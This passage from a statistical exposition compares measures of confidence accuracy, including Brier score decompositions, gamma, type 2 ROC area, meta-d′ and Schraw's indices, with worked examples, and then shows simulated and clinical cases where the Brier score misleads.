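Expected calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the ratings. Suppose someone rates their confidence in ten answers, with ratings that all differ slightly but are very close to 70%, and gets seven right. If the researcher pools the ratings into one band, the error is about zero. If the researcher treats each rating as its own level, every hit rate is 0% or 100%, and the error is about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

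Neither measure takes any account of sorting, which is why A gets a perfect 0 on both.

### Yates's split of the Brier score

Bias does appear inside the Brier score, though Murphy's three terms hide it. Yates brought it out by treating the score as the mean squared difference between two lists of numbers, the ratings and the outcomes. The standard formula for such a difference gives

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of ratings + bias² − 2 × covariance

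The variance of the outcomes is the uncertainty term, a(1 − a). The covariance measures whether ratings and outcomes rise and fall together. It equals a(1 − a) times the difference between mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong ones. That difference is the slope of a line through the two averages.

B's mean confidence is 86.7% on right answers and 70% on wrong ones, so the slope is 0.167 and the covariance is 0.167 × 0.24 = 0.04. B's ratings are 100% half the time and 60% the other half, each 20 points from their mean, so their variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The bias is 0.20, and its square is 0.04. Subtracting twice the covariance gives a Brier score of 0.24 + 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.24, where the first term is the variance of the outcomes.

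| Respondent | Variance of outcomes | Variance of ratings | Bias² | Covariance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

B and C have identical rows because squaring the bias loses its sign. Anyone who reports Yates's terms therefore needs to report the signed bias too. However, the split does not group answers by confidence level, so it works for ratings such as 71.3% without pooling them into bands.

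Yates also divided the variance of the ratings into two parts. If B had rated every right answer 86.7% and every wrong answer 70%, the variance would have been 0.0067. The remaining 0.0333 is scatter, the variation in B's ratings among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Scatter raises the Brier score without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The variance term can mislead, because it seems to reward ratings that never vary. A has a variance of zero, but this also forces the covariance to zero. Hebling Vieira rearranged the terms so that none of them can be negative:

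Brier score = (σ_c − σ_x)² + 2(σ_c σ_x − covariance) + bias²

Here σ_c and σ_x are the standard deviations of the ratings and the outcomes. The best ratings vary as much as the outcomes, correlate perfectly with them and have the same mean. All of A's 0.24 now falls in the first term, because A's ratings don't vary. B's score divides into 0.08 for varying too little, 0.12 for imperfect correlation and 0.04 for bias.

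Yates tried his split of the Brier score on 38 students and faculty members who predicted the winners of 20 college basketball games. He converted their answers into probabilities that the home team would win. The best forecaster scored 0.176 and the worst 0.369, yet the worst was less biased, underrating home teams by 12 percentage points compared with 16 for the best. The covariance accounts for 0.16 of the 0.19 difference in their scores. The best forecaster's average probability for home teams was 28 points higher when they won than when they lost, while the worst forecaster's was 7.5 points lower when they won.

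### Gamma and the type 2 ROC area

Two other measures of discrimination consider only the order of the ratings. Both start by pairing each right answer with each wrong one. A pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher rating, discordant if the wrong one does, and tied if the ratings are equal. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which memory researchers have long used, ignores the ties:

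gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

Gamma runs from −1 to +1. B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The 40 right answers at 100% rank above the 30 wrong ones at 60%, giving 1,200 concordant pairs. The 20 right answers at 60% rank below the 10 wrong ones at 100%, giving 200 discordant pairs. The other 1,000 pairs tie and are left out, so gamma is (1,200 − 200)/(1,200 + 200), or 0.71. It is also 0.71 for C. For A and D every pair ties, so gamma is undefined (0/0).

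The other measure is the area under a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, which engineers developed for judging detectors. Psychologists call the curve "type 2" when the thing to detect is whether one's own answer is right. Each confidence level serves as a threshold, and the curve plots the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. With a threshold of 100%, B's shares are 67% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 60%, both shares are 100%. Joining these points to the origin with straight lines gives an area of 0.71. C has the same area. A and D have straight diagonals and an area of 0.50, which indicates no discrimination.

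The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For B that is (1,200 + 500)/2,400, again 0.71. Gamma rounds to the same number by coincidence, since chance level is 0 for gamma and 0.5 for the area.

Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, prove that when there are no ties, gamma equals twice the area minus one. For B, this formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.71. The difference comes entirely from the 1,000 tied pairs, which the usual formula for gamma leaves out. Their example is a person who recalls 30 of 50 word pairs after rating how likely she is to remember each one. Gamma is 0.904 when her ratings are grouped into ten bands, 0.915 with five and 0.932 with two, although her memory and ratings are the same in each case. The formula based on the area came closer to the true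 value than the usual one in 31 of 36 simulated set-ups, though it tended to be slightly low.

Both measures ignore the level of the ratings. Subtracting 40 points from all of B's ratings produces C's, and no pair changes its order.

A habit of giving most ratings at one end of a coarse scale is harder to correct for. Fleming and Lau describe a shy person who rates every answer "low" even though she may have some insight into which ones are right. They favour the area over gamma because, in theory, it doesn't depend on how freely someone uses high ratings. But if she rates every answer "low", her area is 0.50, like A's, and no formula can detect from her ratings whether she has any insight.

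### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

The type 2 area also tends to rise as the task gets easier, which matters when people differ in ability. This can be explained with signal detection theory. Suppose the task is to say whether a faint shape is present. Each trial produces some internal evidence, drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for "present" and one for "absent". The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well the person can do the task. The person answers according to which side of a dividing point the evidence falls on, and an ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from that point.

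For an ideal observer with no preference for either answer, the type 2 area is about 0.58 at 60% accuracy, 0.71 at 75% and 0.86 at 90%. The observer makes perfect use of its evidence at all three levels, but looks far better at judging its own answers at 90% accuracy than at 60%.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, the value of d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced the confidence ratings that a person gave. If meta-d′ equals the person's actual d′, their confidence uses all the evidence behind their answers.

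For example, suppose someone gets 75% right on such a task, with no preference for either answer, so that d′ is 1.35. She says "high confidence" on 60% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ who said "high" on 40% of wrong answers would say it on 70% of right ones. Her ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of about 0.85, so this is her meta-d′, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.63. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and in their interpretation she loses about 37% of the evidence between answering and rating her confidence.

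Meta-d′ cannot be calculated for A to D, because their questions have several possible answers and the standard model covers only choices between two. B's lower group would be unlikely on a two-choice test, because anyone whose answers in some recognisable group were right only 40% of the time would do better to reverse them.

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes extreme when d′ is close to zero, so Fleming and Lau suggest taking its logarithm or using the difference between the two. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, found that meta-d′ usually stays stable when a person shifts their thresholds for answering or for claiming confidence, but can become unstable in extreme cases. They also found that the type 2 area can change with a person's preference for one answer over the other, so it isn't completely free of bias.

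These results come mostly from theory and simulation. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on real data from six large experiments in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. The measures included gamma, the type 2 area, meta-d′ and its ratio to d′. To check that each one measures insight, he altered a few of the ratings, lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones, and every measure fell. In one dataset, meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

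The measures depended only weakly on people's general level of confidence, but many depended strongly on how well they did the task. Two halves of the same person's data agreed very closely, but most measures had poor reliability when the same people came back for another session. This makes it hard to treat discrimination as a stable personal trait. Short tests add to the problem, since spoiling 2% of trials moved the average measure by only about a third of a standard deviation in blocks of 50 trials, compared with a full standard deviation in blocks of 400.

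### Schraw's five indices

Educational psychologists often use five indices that Gregory Schraw listed in 2009. *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Metacognitive Monitoring* (Komori, 2016) reprints the formulas for all but relative accuracy, which is a correlation. With c for confidence and x for the outcome, the indices for the four respondents are as follows.

| Index | Formula | A | B | C | D |
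|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute accuracy | (1/N) Σ (c − x)² | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Relative accuracy | correlation of c with x | undefined | 0.41 | 0.41 | undefined |
| Bias | (1/N) Σ (c − x) | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Scatter | (1/N) [N right × variance of c when right − N wrong × variance of c when wrong] | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Discrimination | (1/N) [sum of c when right − sum of c when wrong] | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

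The absolute accuracy index is identical to the Brier score when each answer is simply right or wrong. The only difference between the formulas is that Schraw's has a "performance score" where Brier's has an outcome. The index's name is misleading because a lower value is better, and because the index depends on knowledge as well as on how accurate the confidence is. Everything proved about the Brier score in the last section also applies to the index.

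Komori gave 81 students a test in which they listened to sentences, judged whether each was true, remembered its first word and then rated their confidence in each word they recalled. She compared the 25 students with the largest memory capacity to the 25 with the smallest. The absolute accuracy index was 0.06 for the high-capacity group and 0.12 for the low-capacity group, and she concluded that people with more capacity monitor their memory better.

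Bias was nearly the same in both groups, at −0.07 and −0.06. Since mean confidence was 89% and 82%, about 96% of the rated words were correct in the first group and 88% in the second. Those accuracies give uncertainty terms of about 0.04 and 0.11. The difference between these terms is as large as the whole gap between the groups' Brier scores, so better recall alone could explain the gap.

The discrimination index has a worse fault. It subtracts one sum from another, so someone with many right answers gets a high value however they rate them. D rates every answer 100%, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet has by far the highest index, 0.80. B and C distinguish right from wrong answers equally well but get 0.24 and 0.16. *Aspects of self-regulated learning and their influence on the mathematics achievement*, a study of fifth graders, uses this index and takes any positive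 value to mean that a pupil was more confident on right answers than on wrong ones. But A gives every answer the same rating and still has a positive index, 0.12.

Comparing averages instead of sums fixes this. Yates's slope is the mean confidence on right answers minus the mean confidence on wrong answers, and it is 0 for A and D and 0.167 for both B and C. Unlike gamma and the type 2 area, it still depends on how widely people spread their ratings.

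Measures with the same name can differ. Lingel, Lenhart and Schneider (2019), in *Metacognition in mathematics*, also report an "Absolute Accuracy Index", but theirs is the number of problems a pupil solved minus the number the pupil judged to be solved. This is signed bias with the sign reversed, measured in problems. A pupil who solves ten of twenty problems but believes he solved only the other ten gets a perfect 0 on their index. On Schraw's index, with yes/no judgments coded as 1 and 0, he gets 1, the worst possible value.

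Lingel and colleagues also use the Hamann coefficient, which is the share of judgments that match the result minus the share that don't. With the same yes/no coding, the Brier score is the share of mismatches, so the Hamann coefficient equals 1 minus twice the Brier score. Their 109 seventh graders were generally overconfident, which left some combinations of judgment and result with few or no cases. This pushed gamma to its limits and can also make it impossible to calculate, as with D.

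Researchers disagree on how much the choice of index matters. Lingel and colleagues report that one research team found correlations above 0.90 between measures of absolute and relative accuracy, while another found none above 0.15. They themselves found comparatively low correlations between different kinds of measure. *Measure for Measure* (2013) computed ten common indices on one dataset and found that no single index captured all the variation. Two independent factors were needed to account for the indices, sensitivity (how often people recognise their right answers) and specificity (how often they recognise their wrong ones).

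### The word "resolution"

"Resolution" has a third meaning in memory research, besides the two that Sanders and Murphy gave it. Higham and Higham, among others, use it for the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones, which is the kind of discrimination that gamma measures.

An example in Fleming and Lau's review shows how easily the meanings run together. A person gives 90% to every answer that is right and 80% to every answer that is wrong, and she gets 60% right. Fleming and Lau describe her resolution as good and add that it could be higher if she used more diverse ratings. By the formula they print, which is Murphy's, it could not. The hit rate is 100% at the 90% level and 0% at the 80% level, so

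resolution = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

This equals the uncertainty term, 0.6 × 0.4, which is the maximum possible resolution. The type 2 area and gamma are also at their maximum of 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The confusion comes from Fleming and Lau defining resolution in words as the variance of the ratings, although their formula uses the variance of the hit rates. The variance of her ratings is only 0.0024. Spreading them out would increase it, and would also increase Yates's slope, which is only 0.10. If she said 95% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones, the slope would rise to 0.75, but her resolution would stay at 0.24.

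Her Brier score would also improve, from 0.262 to 0.0175. Her current score is worse than A's 0.24, and worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time, even though she identifies her mistakes perfectly. All of it is calibration error, since outcomes don't vary within each confidence level, and most of it comes from saying 80% on answers that are always wrong. Her signed bias is +0.26 and her expected calibration error is 0.38. The two differ because she is overconfident at 80% but slightly underconfident at 90%, where every answer is right.

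Higham and Higham make a similar slip when they write that resolution is best if people use the extremes of the scale. Someone who gives 6 to every right answer and 5 to every wrong one has a gamma of 1, the same as someone who gives 6 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one.

Murphy's resolution also differs from the rank measures in ignoring whether higher ratings go with higher hit rates. Yates's second market analyst, whose stocks always rise when he says 20% and never when he says 70%, has the maximum possible resolution, but he scores badly on the other three measures, with a gamma of −1, a type 2 area of 0 and a slope of −0.50. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had implied that one can judge resolution from the slope of a calibration curve, which plots hit rates against ratings. Yates replied that the two have no necessary relationship, and illustrated this with the curve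 of a hypothetical forecaster with perfect resolution, whose hit rate at every level is either 0% or 100%. The analyst's curve is another counterexample, since it slopes steeply downwards.

### One estimate of the whole result

Many studies ask for no confidence ratings on individual answers. They ask people once how many questions they think they got right, or how good their memory is, and compare the reply with the actual result. Self-assessment accuracy is how close the two come:

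self-assessment error = estimated share correct − actual share correct

Some studies keep the sign of the error and others report only its size. If the four respondents estimated their totals by adding up their ratings, they would expect 60, 80, 40 and 100 right answers. Their actual totals are 60, 60, 60 and 90, so their errors would be 0, +0.20, −0.20 and +0.10, the same as their signed bias. Real estimates may differ from the sum of the ratings. *The role of math anxiety*, a study of adults doing fraction problems, notes that people probably use different cues to judge their overall performance than to judge a single problem.

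B's squared error of 0.04 is only the bias term in Yates's split of the Brier score. Calculating the other terms requires a confidence rating for each answer, so squaring the error doesn't give a Brier score.

This is why a single estimate can't separate bias from discrimination. A and the person in Fleming and Lau's example both get 60 out of 100 right. A estimates 60 and so looks perfectly self-aware, despite being unable to identify a single mistake. The other person could identify every mistake, but she would look badly deluded if she added up her ratings and estimated 86. Fleming and Lau make the same point about people who rate their memory from 1 to 10. A large error could come from reluctance to give oneself a low rating or from being unaware of one's own failures, and there is no way to tell which from the rating alone.

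Luck also affects the error. Someone who knows they have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will estimate 60%, but their actual share correct has a standard deviation of 15 points on a ten-question test and 5 points on a hundred-question test. Short tests therefore make well-calibrated people seem to misjudge their own accuracy.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes a common pattern in which people overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. It attributes this to statistical noise and people's imperfect knowledge of how they did. If someone is unsure how a test went, a sensible estimate lies between their impression and a typical score. That estimate will tend to be too high after a very hard test and too low after a very easy one.

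These problems affect the best-known finding from single estimates, the 1999 result by Justin Kruger and David Dunning that the worst performers misjudge themselves most. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do well as to notice that they are doing badly. Fleming and Lau point out that an ideal observer with less evidence would also make noisier ratings, so some such pattern should appear even if low performers make full use of what they know. They suggest collecting a rating for each answer and testing whether the ratio meta-d′/d′ is lower in less skilled people. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring*, a study of academic tests, gives a related warning. Because the bias score is calculated by subtracting actual performance, a statistical model that also uses performance to predict that score can find relationships that come only from the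 subtraction.

### Whether to leave out the level of confidence

The case for bias-free measures such as meta-d′ is that how high someone's ratings are overall may reveal little about their insight. Rahnev notes that people can choose to use the upper or lower part of a scale, just as they can choose to say "yes" more often in a detection task. A cautious person and a bold one may know equally well which of their answers are likely to be wrong. If a researcher is comparing memory in two groups of patients, or looking for the brain regions behind insight, a measure that changes with people's modesty will confuse modesty with insight. The overall level of ratings is also usually easier to correct afterwards, as with B's ratings, than poor discrimination.

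Fleming and Lau recommend bias-free measures for studying insight, but they say freedom from bias is an advantage only if there is a good reason to exclude bias. Someone who has to act on a rating usually has no such reason. A court that hears one witness say she is 90% sure needs to know how often witnesses who say 90% are right, because it can't compare her rating with her ratings of a hundred other memories. In *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012) had people watch a video of a bank robbery and answer questions about it. They argued that there may be more informative ways to analyse confidence than correlations, and measured calibration as well.

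B and C show how ratings at the wrong level can reduce a buyer's profit. Suppose each answer comes with a ticket that pays 1 if the answer is right, and a buyer buys every ticket priced below its answer's rating. At a price of 0.50, a buyer using B's ratings buys all 100 tickets, which cost 50 and pay 60, for a profit of 10. A buyer using C's ratings buys only the stronger fifty, which cost 25 and pay 40, for a profit of 15. At a price of 0.70, the buyer using B's ratings buys the stronger fifty and makes 5, while the buyer using C's ratings buys none.

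A buyer with the correct figures of 80% and 40% would make 15 at the first price and 5 at the second. B's overconfidence is therefore costly at the lower price, and C's underconfidence is costly at the higher one. B and C have the same gamma, type 2 area, Brier score and expected calibration error, so the buyer needs signed bias to know which way to adjust.

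## Calculated and simulated cases in which the score misleads

In a simulation, unlike in real data, the researcher chooses the true probability that each answer is correct or each person is ill. The researcher can then calculate what a perfect forecaster would score and how much each kind of error would add.

### Perfect predictions with high scores

Hoessly simulated medical predictions. Each simulated patient had a true chance of the event, and a random draw with that chance decided whether the event happened. The Brier score then compared the outcome with a prediction. Hoessly ran every combination of true chances and predictions 5,000 times, with 300 or 1,000 patients in each run. Some of the true chances followed a mathematical pattern, such as an even spread from 0 to 1. Others came from models fitted to a US health survey, in which 26% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis.

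| True chances | Predictions | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Perfect | 0.167 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Random errors of up to 0.2 either way | 0.179 |
| Beta(2,2), bunched around 0.5 | Perfect | 0.200 |
| Smoking | Perfect | 0.168 |
| Smoking | 0.1 too high | 0.178 |
| Osteoporosis | Perfect | 0.054 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.1 too high | 0.064 |

A perfect prediction states each patient's true chance exactly, so it has no calibration error. Its Brier score is still 0.167 when those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because that is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the true chance. The perfect smoking model scores about the same.

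The osteoporosis model that overstates everyone's risk by 10 percentage points scores 0.064, lower than the perfect smoking model's 0.168. Anyone who read the lower score as better calibration would pick the wrong model. Osteoporosis is rare and most people's risk of it is close to zero, so it is much easier to predict than smoking.

The difficulty of the cases can easily affect the Brier score more than the quality of the predictions does. If a patient's true chance of an event is 20% instead of 10%, the expected score is 0.07 higher even if both predictions are exactly right. An error of 10 percentage points in the prediction adds only 0.01.

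Comparing only groups in which the event is equally common doesn't solve the problem. In two of the simulated groups the event happens half the time, yet perfect predictions in one (0.200) score worse than predictions with random errors of up to 20 points in the other (0.179). Hoessly's text attributes the 0.200 to a distribution called Beta(5,5), but the table gives it as Beta(2,2), and the arithmetic agrees with the table. For a Beta(a,b) distribution, perfect predictions have an expected score of

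ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

This is 4/20 = 0.200 for Beta(2,2) and 25/110 = 0.227 for Beta(5,5), where the chances cluster more tightly around 50%. The conclusion holds for both distributions and would have been stronger with Beta(5,5).

Even perfect risk predictions can also score only slightly better than a constant forecast. Giving every person in the survey a 7% chance of osteoporosis would score about 0.065, and giving each person their exact risk would improve this only to 0.054. A researcher who rejected a model because it barely beat the constant forecast might be rejecting the best possible model. A score of 0 requires every prediction to be exactly 0% or 100% and correct, and Hoessly notes that in medicine this probably indicates overfitting or a mistake.

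### One score from two kinds of error

Hoessly also altered the perfect predictions in two ways. One version added 0.1 to every prediction. The other added or subtracted 0.1 at random, with equal probability for each patient. Both versions kept the predictions between 0 and 1, and both scored 0.176 when the chances were evenly spread.

The average prediction was 0.095 too high in the version that always added 0.1, and exactly right in the version with random errors. The first figure is below 0.1 because predictions cannot go above 1. Calculating Murphy's three terms for a very large number of patients shows where the two versions differ.

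| Predictions | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Always 0.1 too high | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| 0.1 too high or too low at random | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.176 |

Adding 0.1 to every patient's predicted probability doesn't change their order, so nearly all of the harm is to calibration, and subtracting 0.1 would undo it.

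The random errors mostly reduce resolution, through the grouping loss described earlier. Of the patients with a prediction of 60%, half have a true chance of 50% and half have a true chance of 70%, and adjusting the 60% cannot separate them. The small calibration error comes from the ends of the scale. For example, a prediction of 5% can only belong to someone whose true chance is 15%.

For osteoporosis, the version with random errors scores 0.061 and the version with constant overstatement scores 0.064. The scores differ because most people's risk is below 10%, so subtracting 0.1 can only lower their prediction to 0, an error of less than 0.1.

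### Tests for a disease

Medical researchers sometimes use a low Brier score as a reason to recommend a test or model to doctors. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated what happens when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In their example, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but the cancer comes back if the surgeon leaves affected nodes in place.

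The surgeon can choose between two tests. One has a sensitivity of 50% (it detects half of the affected patients) and a specificity of 95% (it correctly clears 95% of unaffected patients). The other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Test | Missed cases | False alarms | Brier score, result read as 0% or 100% | Brier score, result read as a probability |
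|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 100 | 40 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Highly sensitive | 10 | 400 | 0.410 | 0.139 |

If a positive result counts as a predicted probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, the Brier score is the share of patients with a wrong result. The specific test gives 140 wrong results and the sensitive test 410. Assuming that nobody is affected is wrong for only 200 patients, so the sensitive test scores worse than not testing at all.

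A fairer comparison treats each result as the chance of disease that it implies. A positive result on the specific test implies a 71% chance and a negative one 12%. For the sensitive test, the figures are 32% and 2%. Both tests are then perfectly calibrated, but the specific test still has the lower score because it has better resolution. The difference in score therefore doesn't reflect calibration, and it favors the specific test even though most surgeons would want the sensitive one.

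Assel and colleagues compared the tests by net benefit instead. This is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by a weight for how harmful a false alarm is. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the weight is 1/19. The specific test has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.098, and the sensitive test has 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.169.

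The same reversal occurs for prediction models. Assel and colleagues distorted a well-calibrated model in opposite directions, so that for a patient with a 20% risk, one version predicted about 40% and the other about 8%. The version that overstated risk had the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.154) but the higher net benefit for a surgeon who worries mainly about missed cases.

In a study that used Brier scores to compare rules for diagnosing Zika infection, a rule that caught 81% of infections scored much worse than one that caught only 29%, because the second rule rarely gave false alarms.

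Assel and colleagues do not object to the Brier score in general, and say they have used it in the early stages of building a model. They acknowledge that net benefit has a weakness too, since someone has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but argue that such judgments are part of medicine anyway.

### Averaging over decision thresholds

Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, explain these results by relating the Brier score to decisions. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold c. The right threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. At c = 5% a missed case is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, at 20% it is four times as costly, and at 50% the two cost the same. Giving false alarms a weight of c and missed cases a weight of 1 − c, the cost of using a set of predictions is

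cost at c = c × (share of patients who are false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share who are missed cases)

The Brier score is twice the average of this cost over all thresholds c from 0 to 1. When results are read as 0% or 100%, the cost for the specific test is 0.04c + 0.10(1 − c), which averages 0.07. For the sensitive test it is 0.40c + 0.01(1 − c), which averages 0.205. Doubling these averages gives the 0.14 and 0.41 in the table.

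The two tests have the same expected loss at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test has the lower loss below that threshold, and the specific test has the lower loss above it. Four fifths of the average comes from thresholds above 20%, and half of it from thresholds above 50%, where an unnecessary operation would have to be worse than a missed cancer. No surgeon has such a threshold, but the Brier score gives it the same weight as any other.

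The ticket buyer in the previous section was in the same position as this surgeon, with the ticket price as the threshold. A buyer who doesn't yet know what prices will be offered has a good reason to average over all of them, but a surgeon who knows the harm from each kind of error has no such reason to average over thresholds.

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a weighted Brier score, which lets the user give more weight to the thresholds that matter. The score remains strictly proper as long as no range of thresholds has zero weight. They offer several ready-made weightings, including Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15), which both peak at 12.5%, where a missed case counts as seven times as bad as a false alarm.

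The choice between these weightings can matter when two tests are close, as in the lymph node example. For tests with results of 0% or 100%, the loss is linear in c, so only the average threshold matters. Under Beta(3,15) the average threshold is 16.7%, and the sensitive test has the lower loss, 0.075 against 0.090. Under Beta(2,8) the average is 20%, and the two tests tie at 0.088. Zhu and colleagues report that the two weightings gave consistent rankings on their data from prostate cancer patients, and they argue that a roughly sensible weighting is enough, though it isn't when tests are as close as these.

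Zhu and colleagues also simulated two perfectly calibrated models with the same area under the ROC curve and the same Brier score, 0.156 (printed as 0.078 because they halve the score). When low thresholds are given more weight, the models have clearly different costs, 0.096 and 0.073. Their net benefit at a threshold of 30% also differs.

But when Zhu and colleagues distorted the better model's predictions, raising those above 30% and lowering those below, its net benefit at the 30% threshold stayed the same because no prediction crossed the threshold and so no decision changed. The weighted score rose from 0.073 to 0.076. A measure that uses only one threshold is therefore a poor check on calibration, even when it is the right measure for the decision.

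Someone who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the cost at every threshold. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend this plot, called a Murphy curve, in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. They double the cost so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score and the height at the 50% threshold equals the share of wrong yes/no predictions. A forecaster whose curve is lower than another's at every threshold is better under every proper score and for every user. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the threshold.

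They drew these curves for four sets of solar flare forecasts. The forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than those from the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold. But the curves for the Korean forecasts (Brier score 0.184) and the Trinity College Dublin forecasts (0.193) cross. The Dublin forecasts were better for thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones for thresholds above 50%. A satellite operator who takes precautions whenever the chance of a flare is above 10% would therefore do better with the Dublin forecasts, despite their worse Brier score.

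### Chances close to 0% and 100%

Few people have decision thresholds very close to 0% or 100%, but some of the most important decisions depend on probabilities that extreme. Suppose an answer has a 99.9% chance of being right. By the identity derived earlier, someone who says 99% adds (0.999 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.00008 to their expected Brier score. Someone who says 69.1% when the true chance is 70% adds the same amount.

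Yet a rating of 99% implies ten wrong answers in a thousand, when in fact there will be about one. The logarithmic score, introduced earlier with its penalties of −log p and −log(1 − p), reflects this. With natural logarithms, saying 99% instead of 99.9% adds

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.007

while saying 69.1% instead of 70% adds only about 0.0002. The first error costs about 35 times as much as the second.

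If two people rated the same answers, and one always said 99% and the other always said 99.9%, the Brier and logarithmic scores would usually agree on whose confidence was closer to the share of correct answers. Which person scored better would depend only on how many answers were wrong. The person who says 99.9% gets the better Brier score if fewer than 0.55% are wrong, and the better logarithmic score if fewer than 0.39% are.

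Over a thousand such answers, saying 99% instead of 99.9% adds about 0.08 to the total of squared gaps, while one wrong answer at 60% confidence adds 0.36. In a larger set, luck on one ordinary question can therefore hide the difference between a stated error rate of one in a hundred and one in a thousand. On the logarithmic score, saying 99% instead of 99.9% adds 6.7 over the thousand answers, and the wrong answer at 60% adds 0.9.

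The Brier score can also mislead when probabilities are low. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018; first circulated in 2004) considers an event with a true chance of 10%. One forecaster says 0% every time and another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who says the event is impossible does better. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster and the 25% forecast not so bad, and concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

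*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that overestimates and underestimates of the same size add the same amount to the expected Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* shows that, as a result, when an event's true chance is below 50%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast of more than twice the true chance. In the days before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, one model put the chance of a strong earthquake nearby at about one in a thousand. If that was right, a forecast of 0% would have had a better expected score than a forecast of 0.21%.

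In Jewson's example, a forecast misleads only people whose threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true chance of 10%. The 0% forecast misleads people with thresholds below 10%, such as those who would evacuate a building at a 5% chance. The 25% forecast misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%, who will take precautions that aren't worthwhile. Jewson's intuition that the 25% forecast is better is right for the first group. The 25% forecast scores worse because the Brier score counts all thresholds equally and the second range is wider.

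Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the logarithmic score is also an average over thresholds, but with weights proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). A threshold of 99.5% gets about fifty times the weight of a threshold of 50%. The weights grow without limit towards 0% and 100%, which is why a wrong answer at 100% confidence gets an infinite penalty.

This can make the score useless for comparing people. Of the four respondents in the earlier tables, B and D each gave ten wrong answers at 100% confidence, so both have an infinite logarithmic score. A, who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, scores 0.67, and C scores 0.68. The logarithmic score distinguishes the overconfident B from the underconfident C, which the Brier score cannot do. But it also gives A a far better score than D, who got ninety answers right to A's sixty, and would do so even if D had made only one mistake.

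The Korean solar flare forecasts also have an infinite logarithmic score, although they were nearly the best calibrated of the four sets. Their calibration term was 0.007, compared with 0.034 for the Dublin forecasts, whose logarithmic score was 0.587.

Jewson prefers the likelihood, the probability that the forecasts gave to everything that happened, which ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score. The likelihood is higher for the 0% forecast than for the 25% forecast whenever the event never happens, and with a true chance of 10% there is a 35% chance of that in ten trials. Jewson is therefore wrong to write that the likelihood favours the 25% forecast in every sample. When the record is short, both the Brier score and the likelihood can favour an overconfident forecaster.

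### Sampling error

Most of the results so far are averages over very large numbers of answers. Real tests are short, so luck affects both the Brier score and its parts.

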